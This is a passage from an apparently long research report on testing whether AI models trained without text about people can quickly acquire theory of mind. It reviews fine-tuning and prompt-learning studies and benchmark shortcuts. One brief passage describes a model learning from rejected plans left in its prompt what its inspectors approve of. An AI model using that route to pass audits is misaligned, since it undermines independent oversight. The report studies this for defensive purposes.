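Suppose a developer reports that a domain-restricted model needed twenty times as much training on false-belief stories as a comparison model. The developer could have kept people out of the corpus more thoroughly, or could have trained the model against text about people. In the latter case, the model might still hold some knowledge of them. A tester who relies on learning speed needs access to the training record, because only that record can show which happened.

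## Fine-tuning on theory of mind and human behaviour

The models in the filtering experiments lacked knowledge of medicine or biology. Researchers have also taught models social skills, which a domain-restricted model should lack, but they started with ordinary language models already trained on vast amounts of human writing. These experiments show roughly how many examples such a model needs to do well on tests of social understanding. It is much harder to tell from the results whether a model has learned the skill or only how to pass the test.

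### False-belief tasks

In a false-belief task, such as the story of Anna's keys, the participant predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Wimmer and Perner introduced the task in 1983 to study young children. The belief has to be false to distinguish a child who keeps track of what Anna believes from one who just says where the keys are. If Ben had left the keys alone, both would correctly answer "in the drawer".

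A first-order question asks what someone believes, and a second-order question asks what one person believes about another person's belief. Suppose Anna watches through the window while Ben moves the keys from the drawer to the shelf, and Ben does not notice her. Anna will look on the shelf, but Ben thinks she will look in the drawer. A fourth-order question might ask where Ben thinks Carla thinks David thinks Anna thinks the keys are. Hi-ToM, a widely used test, has questions up to the fourth order.

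In many theory of mind tests, a computer program writes the stories. It moves characters and objects between rooms, records who saw what, and works out the answers from that record. This gives researchers as many reliable questions as they want, but it also means that a fairly short program can answer all of them.

### How many examples ordinary models need

Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced an early large training set of this kind in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*. Their system, ExploreToM, searches for plots that existing models get wrong. The plots can include a character who secretly watches an event, or one who is in the room but distracted. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 79,700 questions with their stories and answers, leaving out plots with either kind of character. They then tried the model on five existing tests.

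| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi (short generated stories) | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM (up to fourth order) | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM (short stories) | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (longer stories; F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| FANToM (long conversations) | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The gains were largest on ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose stories most resemble the training stories. Sclar and colleagues trained the model on at most 300 tokens at a time, and they attribute the lack of progress on FANToM to its longer conversations, which can exceed 1,000 tokens.

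The content of the examples mattered as well as their number. Sclar and colleagues trained five more models on 85,000 examples each, varying the share of stories in which at least one question required theory of mind. The models needed a high share to score well on ToMi. Such stories are rare unless someone selects for them. In at least 78% of the plots the researchers generated at random, all the characters held the same relevant beliefs. The researchers suspect that much ordinary text, such as news articles, also gives a model little practice in tracking beliefs that differ. If so, the amount of text about people that gets past a developer's filter is a poor guide to how much practice a model has had with false beliefs.

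Beliefs about where objects are make up only a small part of social understanding. In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of mental states, including emotions, desires and intentions. They had two copies of a language model role-play a conversation. Before speaking each line, a copy privately wrote down what its character thought, felt or wanted. A question might be how Ethan thinks Liam feels at a certain point, and the right answer is what the copy playing Ethan wrote there. The wrong options are notes for the same character from other points in the conversation, so a model cannot pick out the right answer by style alone.

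Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 7,000 such questions from four sources of scenarios, such as bargaining over a sale. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 74.6% on new conversations from those sources. It rose almost as much on four sources left out of training, from 44.8% to 67.9%.

But on SocialIQa, a separate test of everyday social reasoning, the same model fell from 63.9% to 46.7%. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to their dataset. The format may explain part of the fall, because they trained the model without showing it the answer options. Either way, a researcher who saw only the first two results would have reported that 7,000 examples had greatly improved the model's understanding of people.

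Models can learn to pass some tests from far fewer examples. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five Qwen2.5 models on up to 3,200 questions. Of these, 2,000 were third-order or lower questions about Hi-ToM-style stories, and 1,200 came from ExploreToM. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasoning before each answer and received a reward if the format and the answer were right. The table shows percentage accuracy on fourth-order questions, which were not in the training data.

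| Parameters | Untrained | Supervised, 800 examples | Supervised, 1,600 | Supervised, 3,200 | Reinforcement learning, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 88.2 | 85.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 71.8 | 61.8 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 69.3 | 88.3 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 82.8 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 17.8 | 86.3 | 64.7 | 93.7 | 94.5 |

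With 800 examples, even the smallest model got four out of five fourth-order questions right. Multiple-choice Hi-ToM questions have 15 options, so each correct answer contains at most 3.9 bits of information, and at that rate 800 answers would fit into about 390 bytes. The stories add more, but far too little for a model to learn English from. Nearly everything else the model needed must have come from its earlier training.

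The results are also erratic. Two of the five models did worse with 1,600 examples than with 800, one of them by more than twenty points, and then recovered with 3,200. A developer who trained one model once at each training-set size could easily misjudge how many examples it needs to reach 80%.

The models' scores on school mathematics dropped to nearly zero after supervised training but stayed about the same after reinforcement learning. Perhaps supervised training taught the models to reply with a single word or phrase, which would ruin their performance on problems that need several steps of working.

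### Passing the test without tracking beliefs

In shortcut learning, a model learns a rule that gives the right answers without using the skill the researchers meant to teach. In the earlier example, the rule was to always choose the place the story mentions first.

Lu and colleagues found signs of shortcuts in the reasoning their models wrote. After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses were 88.4% shorter, although its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. For one fourth-order question, the smallest model copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions and gave the same answer as the larger long-context model. The larger models still wrote longer explanations that tracked who had seen what.

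Short explanations are weak evidence by themselves, because a model can work out an answer internally without writing down the steps. The supervised models wrote no reasoning and scored about as well. Lu and colleagues conclude only that models may be able to solve current tests without explicitly simulating anyone's mental state.

Stronger evidence comes from which questions become easy first. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning on 900 questions at a time and compared its accuracy on each order of Hi-ToM question.

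| Training | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First order only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Fourth order only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third order | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

Questions about longer chains of belief should be harder, and before fine-tuning the model mostly did find them harder. After training on first- to third-order questions, it scored highest on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on. Training only on fourth-order questions almost halved its score on first-order ones. A model that can work out what Ben thinks Carla thinks David thinks Anna thinks should also be able to work out what Anna thinks, so this training had probably taught it something specific to the long questions.

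Lu and colleagues' long-context model had achieved almost the same fourth-order score, 94.5%, which they described as successful generalization. Sarangi and Salam regard their own result as evidence that the model exploited patterns in the data. In June 2026, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) supported the second interpretation by identifying such a pattern in Hi-ToM. Answering with the object's location at the time one particular character left is correct 95% of the time overall, and 99% of the time for third- and fourth-order questions.

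They found it while checking eight datasets for shortcuts. They showed a language model a small sample of questions with answers and asked it for simple rules that might predict the answers. They turned each rule into a few lines of code and ran it on other questions from the same dataset. A rule counted as a plausible shortcut if it beat guessing, or always choosing the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well superficial features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the correct option.

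The Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM datasets failed. Two rules were enough to answer 87% of ExploreToM's questions. For questions about which room someone will search, the first rule is to answer with the only room in the story, or the most prominent one. The second is to answer with the last container mentioned. In FANToM, when one option in a two-option factual question said that the text "does not provide" the information, the other option was always correct.

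Some of these rules are not really shortcuts. In ToMi, the rule for questions about where an object "really" is says to name the last container, which is the correct way to answer them. In such cases, Zhong and colleagues show that many questions in a theory-of-mind test do not require theory of mind. This is still a problem for measuring learning speed, because a model can raise its score quickly by getting better at the easy questions. Their objection is more serious for Hi-ToM's third- and fourth-order questions, which seem like they should be the hardest.

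### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

A model that has learned to track beliefs should also improve on tests with stories and question types it wasn't trained on. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of their model on FANToM, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, separately and in every combination. Each version did much better on the datasets it had trained on. For example, training on FANToM alone raised the score on FANToM's yes-or-no questions from 27.0% to 91.5%.

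On OpenToM, which none of the seven had trained on, the untrained model scored 59.2% and the trained ones between 56.9% and 61.8%. With about 600 test questions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance. The FANToM-trained model's new skill did not even carry over to a different question about the same kind of conversation. Asked to list everyone who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, it scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model. Sarangi and Salam conclude that small models do not acquire a general theory of mind in this way.

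Zhong and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion after excluding the four datasets that had failed their check, though they did not filter out individual questions. They trained the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 2,800 OpenToM questions or 2,500 ToMATO-style questions. The results on OpenToM were as follows, in per cent.

| Training | All OpenToM questions | Second-order questions, after training on first-order ones only |
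|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Supervised | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1 | 74.3 |

Reinforcement learning on OpenToM also raised the models' accuracy on two other datasets. On ToMATO, accuracy rose by 2.9 points to 70.4%, and on ExploreToM it rose by nine points to 71.0%. Supervised training on OpenToM lowered accuracy on ToMATO to 56.8% and hardly changed it on ExploreToM.

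The most obvious difference between the two papers is their training data. Both used the same seven-billion-parameter model and rewarded correct answers after written reasoning, so model size and the general training method cannot explain their conflicting results. All three datasets that Sarangi and Salam trained on failed the later check for shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues trained on one of these, ExploreToM, using their own methods, the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3% with reinforcement learning and to 34.2% with supervised training. So they could reproduce the failure to generalize by switching to data with shortcuts.

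However, Zhong and colleagues also used about three times as many examples from each dataset as Sarangi and Salam did, and a learning rate forty times as high. They tested generalization on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM, but on ToMATO and ExploreToM after training on OpenToM, so some of the contrast may come from the choice of test. To isolate the effect of shortcuts, researchers would have to train on both kinds of data and use the same unfamiliar test for each.

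An earlier result also complicates the explanation. Sclar and colleagues trained a model on ExploreToM stories, and its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled, whereas the version of Sarangi and Salam's model trained on 900 ExploreToM questions dropped from 44.4% to 37.1%. Sclar and colleagues used a different base model and 79,700 examples, with the number of questions balanced across story types. A large, balanced training set may make shortcuts less rewarding, but nobody varied the amount and balance of the data with the same model.

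The favourable results are also modest where the test differs most from the training data. The gain on ToMATO was only 2.9 points. The gain on ExploreToM was larger, but Zhong and colleagues had themselves found that two simple rules solve 87% of that dataset, so a score of 71% could reflect better reading or better tracking of objects. The strongest result is the improvement on second-order questions after training on first-order ones, but the test used stories and wording from the same dataset as the training.

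An experiment with altered stories gives better evidence that the model used the relevant parts of a story. Zhong and colleagues had a language model make a small change that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". A model that ignored the change would give its old answer and be wrong. On OpenToM, the alterations lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 83.1% to 66.0% for the one given supervised training.

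From these two scores they calculated how often, at the very least, a model that had answered the original correctly also got the altered version right. With *a* as the accuracy on the originals and *b* as the accuracy on the altered stories,

minimum consistency = (*a* + *b* − 1) ÷ *a*

After reinforcement learning, the model got at most 10.9% of the original stories and 18.8% of the altered ones wrong. Even if it never got both versions of a story wrong, it must have got both right in at least 70.4% of pairs, which is 79% of the originals it answered correctly. The figure for supervised training is 59%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to what the characters want and believe. But the supervised model was trained at a much lower learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

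The models trained with the two methods learned from the same 2,800 questions and scored within six points of each other on OpenToM, the test they had practised for. On ToMATO, one got slightly better and the other considerably worse. Measuring learning speed by the number of examples a model needs to reach 80% on OpenToM would not have revealed this difference.

### From beliefs to behaviour

Predicting behaviour is a separate target from inferring mental states, but if a model can predict what someone with a certain goal and belief would do, a researcher can use it in reverse to infer the goal from what the person does.

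Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, did this with videos of a person looking for objects in an apartment. Their system turns the scene and the person's actions into symbols. A language model then estimates how probable each action would be under different goals and beliefs. Leaving aside the part that updates the beliefs, Bayes' rule gives

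probability of a goal, given the actions ∝ prior probability of the goal × product of the probabilities of the actions under that goal

Suppose the person walks past the fridge and opens a cupboard, and the model gives this action a probability of 0.6 if they want a glass and 0.1 if they want milk. If both goals were equally likely at first, the probability that the person wants a glass is now 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. Each further action updates this figure.

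The training set contained 1,000 computer-generated videos labelled with the person's goals, beliefs and actions. The test had 600 questions about 134 other videos. Without this training, Llama 3.1 scored 65.2% with eight billion parameters, 66.6% with 70 billion and 69.4% with 405 billion. The largest version came close to the score of an older seven-billion-parameter model that had received the training, but did not match it. Training on simulated behaviour therefore raised scores on this test at least as much as a roughly fifty-fold increase in model size. The best system scored 81.3%, compared with 93.0% for people.

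That system did not require anyone to fine-tune the large model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model and compared its predictions with those of an untrained copy. They then used the difference to adjust the large model's predictions:

adjusted probability ∝ large model's probability × (trained small model's probability ÷ untrained small model's probability)

If training doubles the probability that the small model gives to "opens the cupboard", this method doubles that action's weight in the large model's predictions, then rescales the predictions to add up to one. A developer who wants to know how easily someone could give a model social skills might therefore find that the large model is expensive to fine-tune, even though someone else could get much of the benefit by training a small model and using it to steer the large one.

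The people in these videos were simulated and did little more than search for household objects. Fine-tuning on the videos doesn't measure how quickly a model learns to predict what real people will buy, believe or approve of, which is closer to what worried Kumar and Garrabrant. A person looking for a glass usually takes a sensible route to it, so a model could learn much of this behaviour from planning problems. Approval depends on taste, habit and mistakes, which a model is less likely to work out from general reasoning.

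### What the base models had already learned

Every model in these studies had been trained on a vast amount of human text before fine-tuning. Novels, news and online discussions contain many descriptions of what people know, want and wrongly believe, so we should expect the models to improve quickly. Much of that improvement is probably elicitation of what they had already learned.

One sign of this is that models improve without training. When Shinoda and colleagues told the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to reason step by step, its score on ToMATO rose from 47.5% to 60.4%. This gain is about half that from fine-tuning on 7,000 examples. It cannot have come from new knowledge, because the weights did not change. Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that fine-tuning may activate reasoning skills from pretraining.

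None of these experiments includes a never-exposed control, so they provide no value for first effort in the savings formula. Lu and colleagues found that 800 examples were enough for a small model to do well on fourth-order questions, but did not measure how many an otherwise similar model would need if its training data had contained no stories or conversations. The published results are compatible with that model also needing about 800, which would mean the earlier exposure saved nothing on this test, or needing 80,000, which would mean a saving of 99%.

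Lu and colleagues mention that researchers have long built neural networks that track what agents believe in controlled environments. A network trained only in such an environment would be closer to a never-exposed control. But if its designers built it specifically to track beliefs, its learning speed would be weak evidence about a general model trained on mathematics and code.

Part of what models learn from these tests may have little to do with people. Sclar and colleagues separated questions whose answer depends on whose belief they concern from questions to which every character would give the same answer. The second kind requires only keeping track of where things are. On the stories that ExploreToM had selected for their difficulty, models did worse on these supposedly easier questions:

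| Model | Answer depends on the character | Same answer for every character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Mixtral | 45% | 26% |

A model trained on program code might learn false-belief stories of this kind faster than a model trained on novels, even though it knows less about people, because code gives it practice at tracking variables. A developer who assumed that any model learning as fast as an ordinary language model must have social knowledge could then wrongly conclude that the filter had failed.

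## Learning from examples in the prompt

A researcher can also measure in-context learning by counting how many worked examples a model needs in its prompt before it answers new questions well. This takes less compute than fine-tuning and works on models the researcher can use but not retrain.

But a few examples may only indicate which task the model should do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a prompt that pairs the English words "sea", "oysters" and "window" with their French translations and ends with "cheese". A capable model answers "fromage". None of the examples contains that word, so the model cannot have learned it from them. The vocabulary was already in its weights, and the examples only indicated that the task was translation into French.

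Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar view from theory in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They assume that pretraining text comes from a mixture of many hidden tasks, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on the mixture can learn any of these tasks efficiently from a prompt. The examples here serve more to identify the task than to teach it. If that also holds for stories like the one about Anna's keys, a model that succeeds after two examples must have had most of the skill beforehand. If the model can instead learn a new skill from the prompt, its success is much weaker evidence that it already had the skill.

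### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, introduced a way to separate task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies the task from the kinds of inputs and answers it sees, regardless of how they are paired. In task learning, it learns from the examples how inputs and answers are linked. They compared three versions of each prompt. For film reviews, the first version labelled each review correctly as positive or negative. The second assigned these labels at random, so only task recognition could help the model. The third dropped the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, so the model had to learn from the examples which symbol went with which kind of review.

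The experiments covered models of 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 datasets. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten percentage points. Accuracy with random labels then stayed roughly flat, regardless of model size or number of examples. When arbitrary symbols replaced the labels, small models gained little from more examples, while large ones improved steeply. With 16 such examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with correct labels.

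Success with arbitrary symbols does not prove that a model has learned a new distinction. A model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to learn which symbol stands for which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that learning arbitrary symbols might be an advanced form of task recognition, and *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) makes the same objection. A model that quickly learned to mark Anna's false beliefs with a 0 and her true ones with a 1 could therefore have already been able to tell them apart.

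In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) later found the two processes in different attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They scored each head in Llama 3 by whether it pushed the model towards the set of possible labels (recognition) or towards the right label within that set (learning). They then disabled the top 3% of each kind and tested the model on prompts with eight examples. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy dropped by about 30%.

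Yang and colleagues also recorded the output of the recognition heads on prompts with examples and added it to the model's activations on prompts without examples. This raised accuracy to about the level the model reached with examples. So on these classification tasks, the model had done badly without examples mainly because it did not recognize what kind of answer to give. The learning heads mattered more when the model had to write a film review with a requested sentiment, a task with no fixed set of labels.

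In speech, too, the link between input and label can matter little. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels in prompts for models that process sound. Shuffling seriously harmed transcription, where the answer can be any sentence, but did little harm when the models chose a speaker's emotion from four options. In the emotion task, the examples had mostly shown the models which options existed and how to format the answer, so a model that names emotions well after a few recordings probably didn't learn to do so from those recordings.

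### Reversed labels

Researchers can also reverse every label, so that good reviews are marked negative and bad ones positive. Unlike random labels, reversed labels follow a rule, which contradicts what the model already knows. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tests this on eight models of one to 12 billion parameters, with one to eight examples in the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, measured against the true labels.

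| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Topic of news articles | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

On the paired questions, eight examples with wrong answers raised the model's score almost as much as eight with right answers. Eight yes-or-no labels contain at most eight bits of information, which is too little to convey what makes two questions equivalent, so the low starting score must have come largely from something other than ignorance of the subject.

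Krishna Kumar concludes from the sentiment results that prompts cannot override the usual meaning of a label in models of this size. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. One reversed example lowered the model's sentiment score by five to ten points and eight lowered it by more than forty, so the model was still moving towards the reversed rule when the experiment stopped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with just over a billion parameters, learned tasks with reversed labels from the prompt.

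A model's resistance to reversed labels could be evidence of what it already knew. Suppose a domain-restricted model reads stories in which Anna sometimes sees Ben move the keys and sometimes doesn't. The right rule is that she looks where she last saw them, and the reversed rule is that she looks in the other place. Both rules depend on where Anna last saw the keys, so a model with no expectations about people should need about as many examples to learn either one. A model that learned the right rule much faster probably already had some grasp of belief.

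Models need more examples when a task has little to do with anything in their training. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested four language models on nine tasks in artificial alphabets, such as deciding whether a string of symbols contains an even number of zeros. Average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, and no prompt contained more than 100. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference. The models did worse when the test questions differed in character from the examples, and older methods such as decision trees beat their average on half of the tasks. The models were from 2023 and 2024 and answered in a single step. Newer ones may need fewer examples.

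### Worked examples of false belief

In one study of theory of mind, two examples made a large difference. In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) wrote a prompt with two short stories, each followed by a question, an explanation of about thirty words and an answer. In one story, Anne leaves lasagna in a blue dish, and while she is out Ian eats it and fills the dish with spaghetti. In the other, ice cream melts overnight while the girls who put it in the freezer are asleep. The models then answered questions about 16 other scenarios, twenty times each. Their accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

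| Model | No examples | Two examples and an instruction to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci-3 | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 79 | 100 |

People scored 87%. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step, without giving it any examples, raised its accuracy by ten points. GPT-3.5-Turbo had often replied that the story did not give enough information, which counted as wrong, so part of its large gain probably came from learning that the question called for a definite answer. Two thirty-word explanations can prompt a model to check who was in the room, but they can hardly teach it from scratch what people know and why.

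A fourth model, Davinci-2, did not improve with examples, although it had scored higher than Davinci-3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo without them. Unlike the other three, it had received no reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model uses prompts poorly, even if it has as much relevant knowledge as a model that improves.

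In other early results, too, examples helped more reliably than instructions. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), which introduced the BigToM test, found that a single example improved every model in every condition, while an instruction to reason step by step helped only sometimes. In *ToMBench* (2024), that instruction almost never helped, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, compared with 86.1% for people. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that examples generally appear to raise theory-of-mind scores.

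Newer models often need no examples. According to *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), reasoning models take a character's point of view without being prompted. Some label a question in their reasoning as "a classic example of a false belief test". Because such models recognize the task with zero examples, the number of examples needed is useless as a measure for them, much as Ebbinghaus's method cannot measure the forgetting of a list that takes only one trial to learn. Recognizing the task also leaves open whether the model reasons about the character or recalls how such puzzles usually end.

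Researchers still dispute whether language models have theory of mind, as *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes. It cites a study of 41 open models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what characters know. *PICTURE* (2026) tests a prompt meant to improve reasoning about false beliefs on 3,340 questions from BigToM, ToMi and FANToM, though models can answer many of the ToMi and FANToM questions using simple shortcuts.

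All of these models had trained on human writing, so their curves do not show how many examples a model would need without it.

### Models trained without any human text

Two models that never trained on ordinary text give some idea of the other case. Evo2 is a family of models with up to 40 billion parameters, trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) gave Evo2 examples of 100 hidden rules, such as reversing a string of eight bits or inverting each bit, with the bits written as DNA letters. They tested Qwen3, an ordinary language model, on the same rules with the bits written as digits.

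After one example, Evo2 did far worse than a program that always guesses the most common output. Its accuracy then rose by about the same amount each time the number of examples doubled, as Qwen3's did. A model can therefore acquire the ability to learn from a prompt without any human language in its training. A large model trained on mathematics and code probably has this ability too, so improvement over a long series of examples about people isn't evidence that text about people got past the filter.

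The rules given to Evo2 were short and abstract, but a preprint from October 2026 used human language. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) describes the Prior-Fitted Language Model (PFLM), which has about 300 million parameters and was trained on 150 billion bytes of computer-generated sequences, none of which came from a real text.

A small random program generates each sequence:

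1. The generator creates between eight and 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1, and links every node to a few others at random.
2. It gives each node a random formula for calculating its next value from the values of the nodes it is linked to. The formula may be a weighted sum, a polynomial or a decision tree, among other types.
3. At each step the nodes update, with a little random noise. Most update every time, but some only every second, fourth or eighth step, or more rarely still, which creates patterns that stretch over long distances.
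4. The first eight nodes each supply one bit, depending on whether their value lies in the upper or lower half of the range. Together the eight bits form one byte, and the next step begins.

In symbols, when node *i* updates, its new value is

*h*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = clip(σᵢ(*f*ᵢ(values of the linked nodes at time *t*)) + noise)

where *f*ᵢ is the random formula, σᵢ is a simple function applied to its result, and "clip" cuts the result off at −1 and 1. Some programs carry out two such rounds of updates before each byte.

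The model receives only the bytes and has to predict the next one. Every training sequence comes from a new program, so memorizing old ones doesn't help. The model can lower its loss only by getting better at inferring from the bytes so far what kind of process is producing them. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports a similar result on simpler material. A network trained on examples of linear functions could learn a new linear function from a prompt about as accurately as standard statistical methods can. But that network was tested on the same kind of function it was trained on, whereas no program in PFLM's training produced Wikipedia articles.

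Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich froze the model's weights and gave it 32 Wikipedia passages of about a million bytes each in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. At the start of a passage, the loss was eight bits per byte, the same as for guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes, it had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The probability the model gave to the correct next byte had risen from 1 in 256 to typically between 19% and 54%. The losses are not directly comparable across languages, because a letter in English usually takes one byte and a character in Hindi or Chinese takes three.

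This is good evidence of learning without earlier exposure. The training data contained no text, the weights did not change, and the model started out no better than chance, so it must have learned about each language from the text in the prompt. The binary digits of π provide a useful check. The model's loss on them stayed at one bit per digit for a million digits, because the digits do not reveal the rule behind them.

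However, the researchers chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting models handled natural language, which let in a little information about language. Kumar and Garrabrant expect information about people to leak through a design process in much the same way. A handful of settings could not have contained any vocabulary or grammar, but they may have helped the model learn language faster than an arbitrary generator would have.

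### Predicting text and understanding people

A falling loss on human text doesn't by itself show that a model understands the people who wrote it. Ordinary compression programs also adapt to a file as they read it, and nobody thinks they know anything about people. PFLM did better than the compressors in the researchers' comparison on six other kinds of data. On program code, for instance, it needed 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for PPMd, a strong general-purpose compressor, and 2.40 for gzip. PFLM may do better by finding subtler patterns, but most of the easy gains still come from spelling, frequent words and stock phrases.

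By a rough calculation, understanding beliefs has little effect on this score. A 300-word story takes up about 1,700 bytes. If understanding a false belief saves one bit per story, by making "drawer" more likely than "shelf" at the end, it lowers the average loss by about 0.0006 bits per byte. PFLM's loss fell by 5.6 to 7.1 bits, and it could have made nearly all of this progress without understanding that people have beliefs.

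Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich make no such claim for it. Their model still predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models do, and they tested it on numbers and sequences rather than on questions about people. The number tasks show that such a model can need many examples to learn a simple skill. After 8,192 examples of which of two three-digit numbers was larger, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% of the time when they differed by a fifteenth. An ordinary assistant compares three-digit numbers correctly without any examples.

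### What the length of the learning curve shows

The most useful evidence from this version of the measure is the contrast between two examples and 8,192. A handful of examples contains too little information to build a skill, so a model that succeeds after a handful probably already had suitable structure. A model that improves steadily over thousands of examples or a million bytes is probably learning the skill from the prompt.

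Between these extremes, the count is hard to interpret. Treat the model as weighing the right task against the alternatives, and let *r* be how many times better the right task predicts each example than they do. Then

odds of the right task after *n* examples = starting odds × *r*ⁿ

If a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 on the right task and *r* = 4, the odds are even after five examples. If the starting odds are about a thousand times worse, at 1 to 1,048,576, the model needs ten examples, only five more. A model that starts at 1 to 1,024 but learns less from each example, with *r* = 2, also needs ten.

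Distinguishing these two models takes a whole curve rather than a single count, because the starting odds set the curve's initial height and *r* sets how fast it rises. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fits curves of this general kind to language models and estimates the starting preference for a task separately from the efficiency of learning. The early part of the curve needs many repetitions with different examples, because performance after one example can depend heavily on which example the researcher chooses (*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, 2025).

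Even a very short curve does not show that the structure came from text about people, since practice with program code could also have supplied it. The formula also assumes that the right task is among the model's candidate tasks. If it is not, the model has to build the rule from simpler parts, which may be why PFLM needed thousands of examples to compare numbers.

Slow relearning is only partly reassuring, because the same learning can happen from the prompt while the model is in use. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, or two fairly long novels. A domain-restricted model that helps engineers may receive their messages, meeting notes and complaints in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biology when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

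The risk is greatest for the independence of audits. Suppose inspectors reject a hundred plans for a transit network, and each rejected plan stays in the prompt with their comments. The model then has a hundred labelled examples from which to learn what these inspectors approve of, even if its weights initially contained nothing about approval. Developers can remove what it has learned by clearing the prompt before each new design, unless the system also saves notes elsewhere.

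## How to test a model trained without data about people

There is no established procedure for measuring how fast a domain-restricted model learns about people, but experiments on unlearning, filtering and fine-tuning suggest what a careful test would include. Researchers would train the model on data about people until it reaches a set score, and count the tokens it needs. They would then repeat the training with other models, and with another subject, because the count means little without a comparison.

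### Running the test

Researchers first have to choose one target, such as false belief, and write questions that require distinctions within it. Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier reading their filtered models' internal activations could tell medical text from other text almost as well as it could with an unfiltered model, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. They also trained models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals, probably because medical text was unfamiliar and so easy to recognize. Similarly, a domain-restricted model might quickly learn to pick out passages about people because it had seen so few of them. Asking where Anna will look for her keys avoids this problem because recognizing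 that a passage is about people isn't enough to answer the question.

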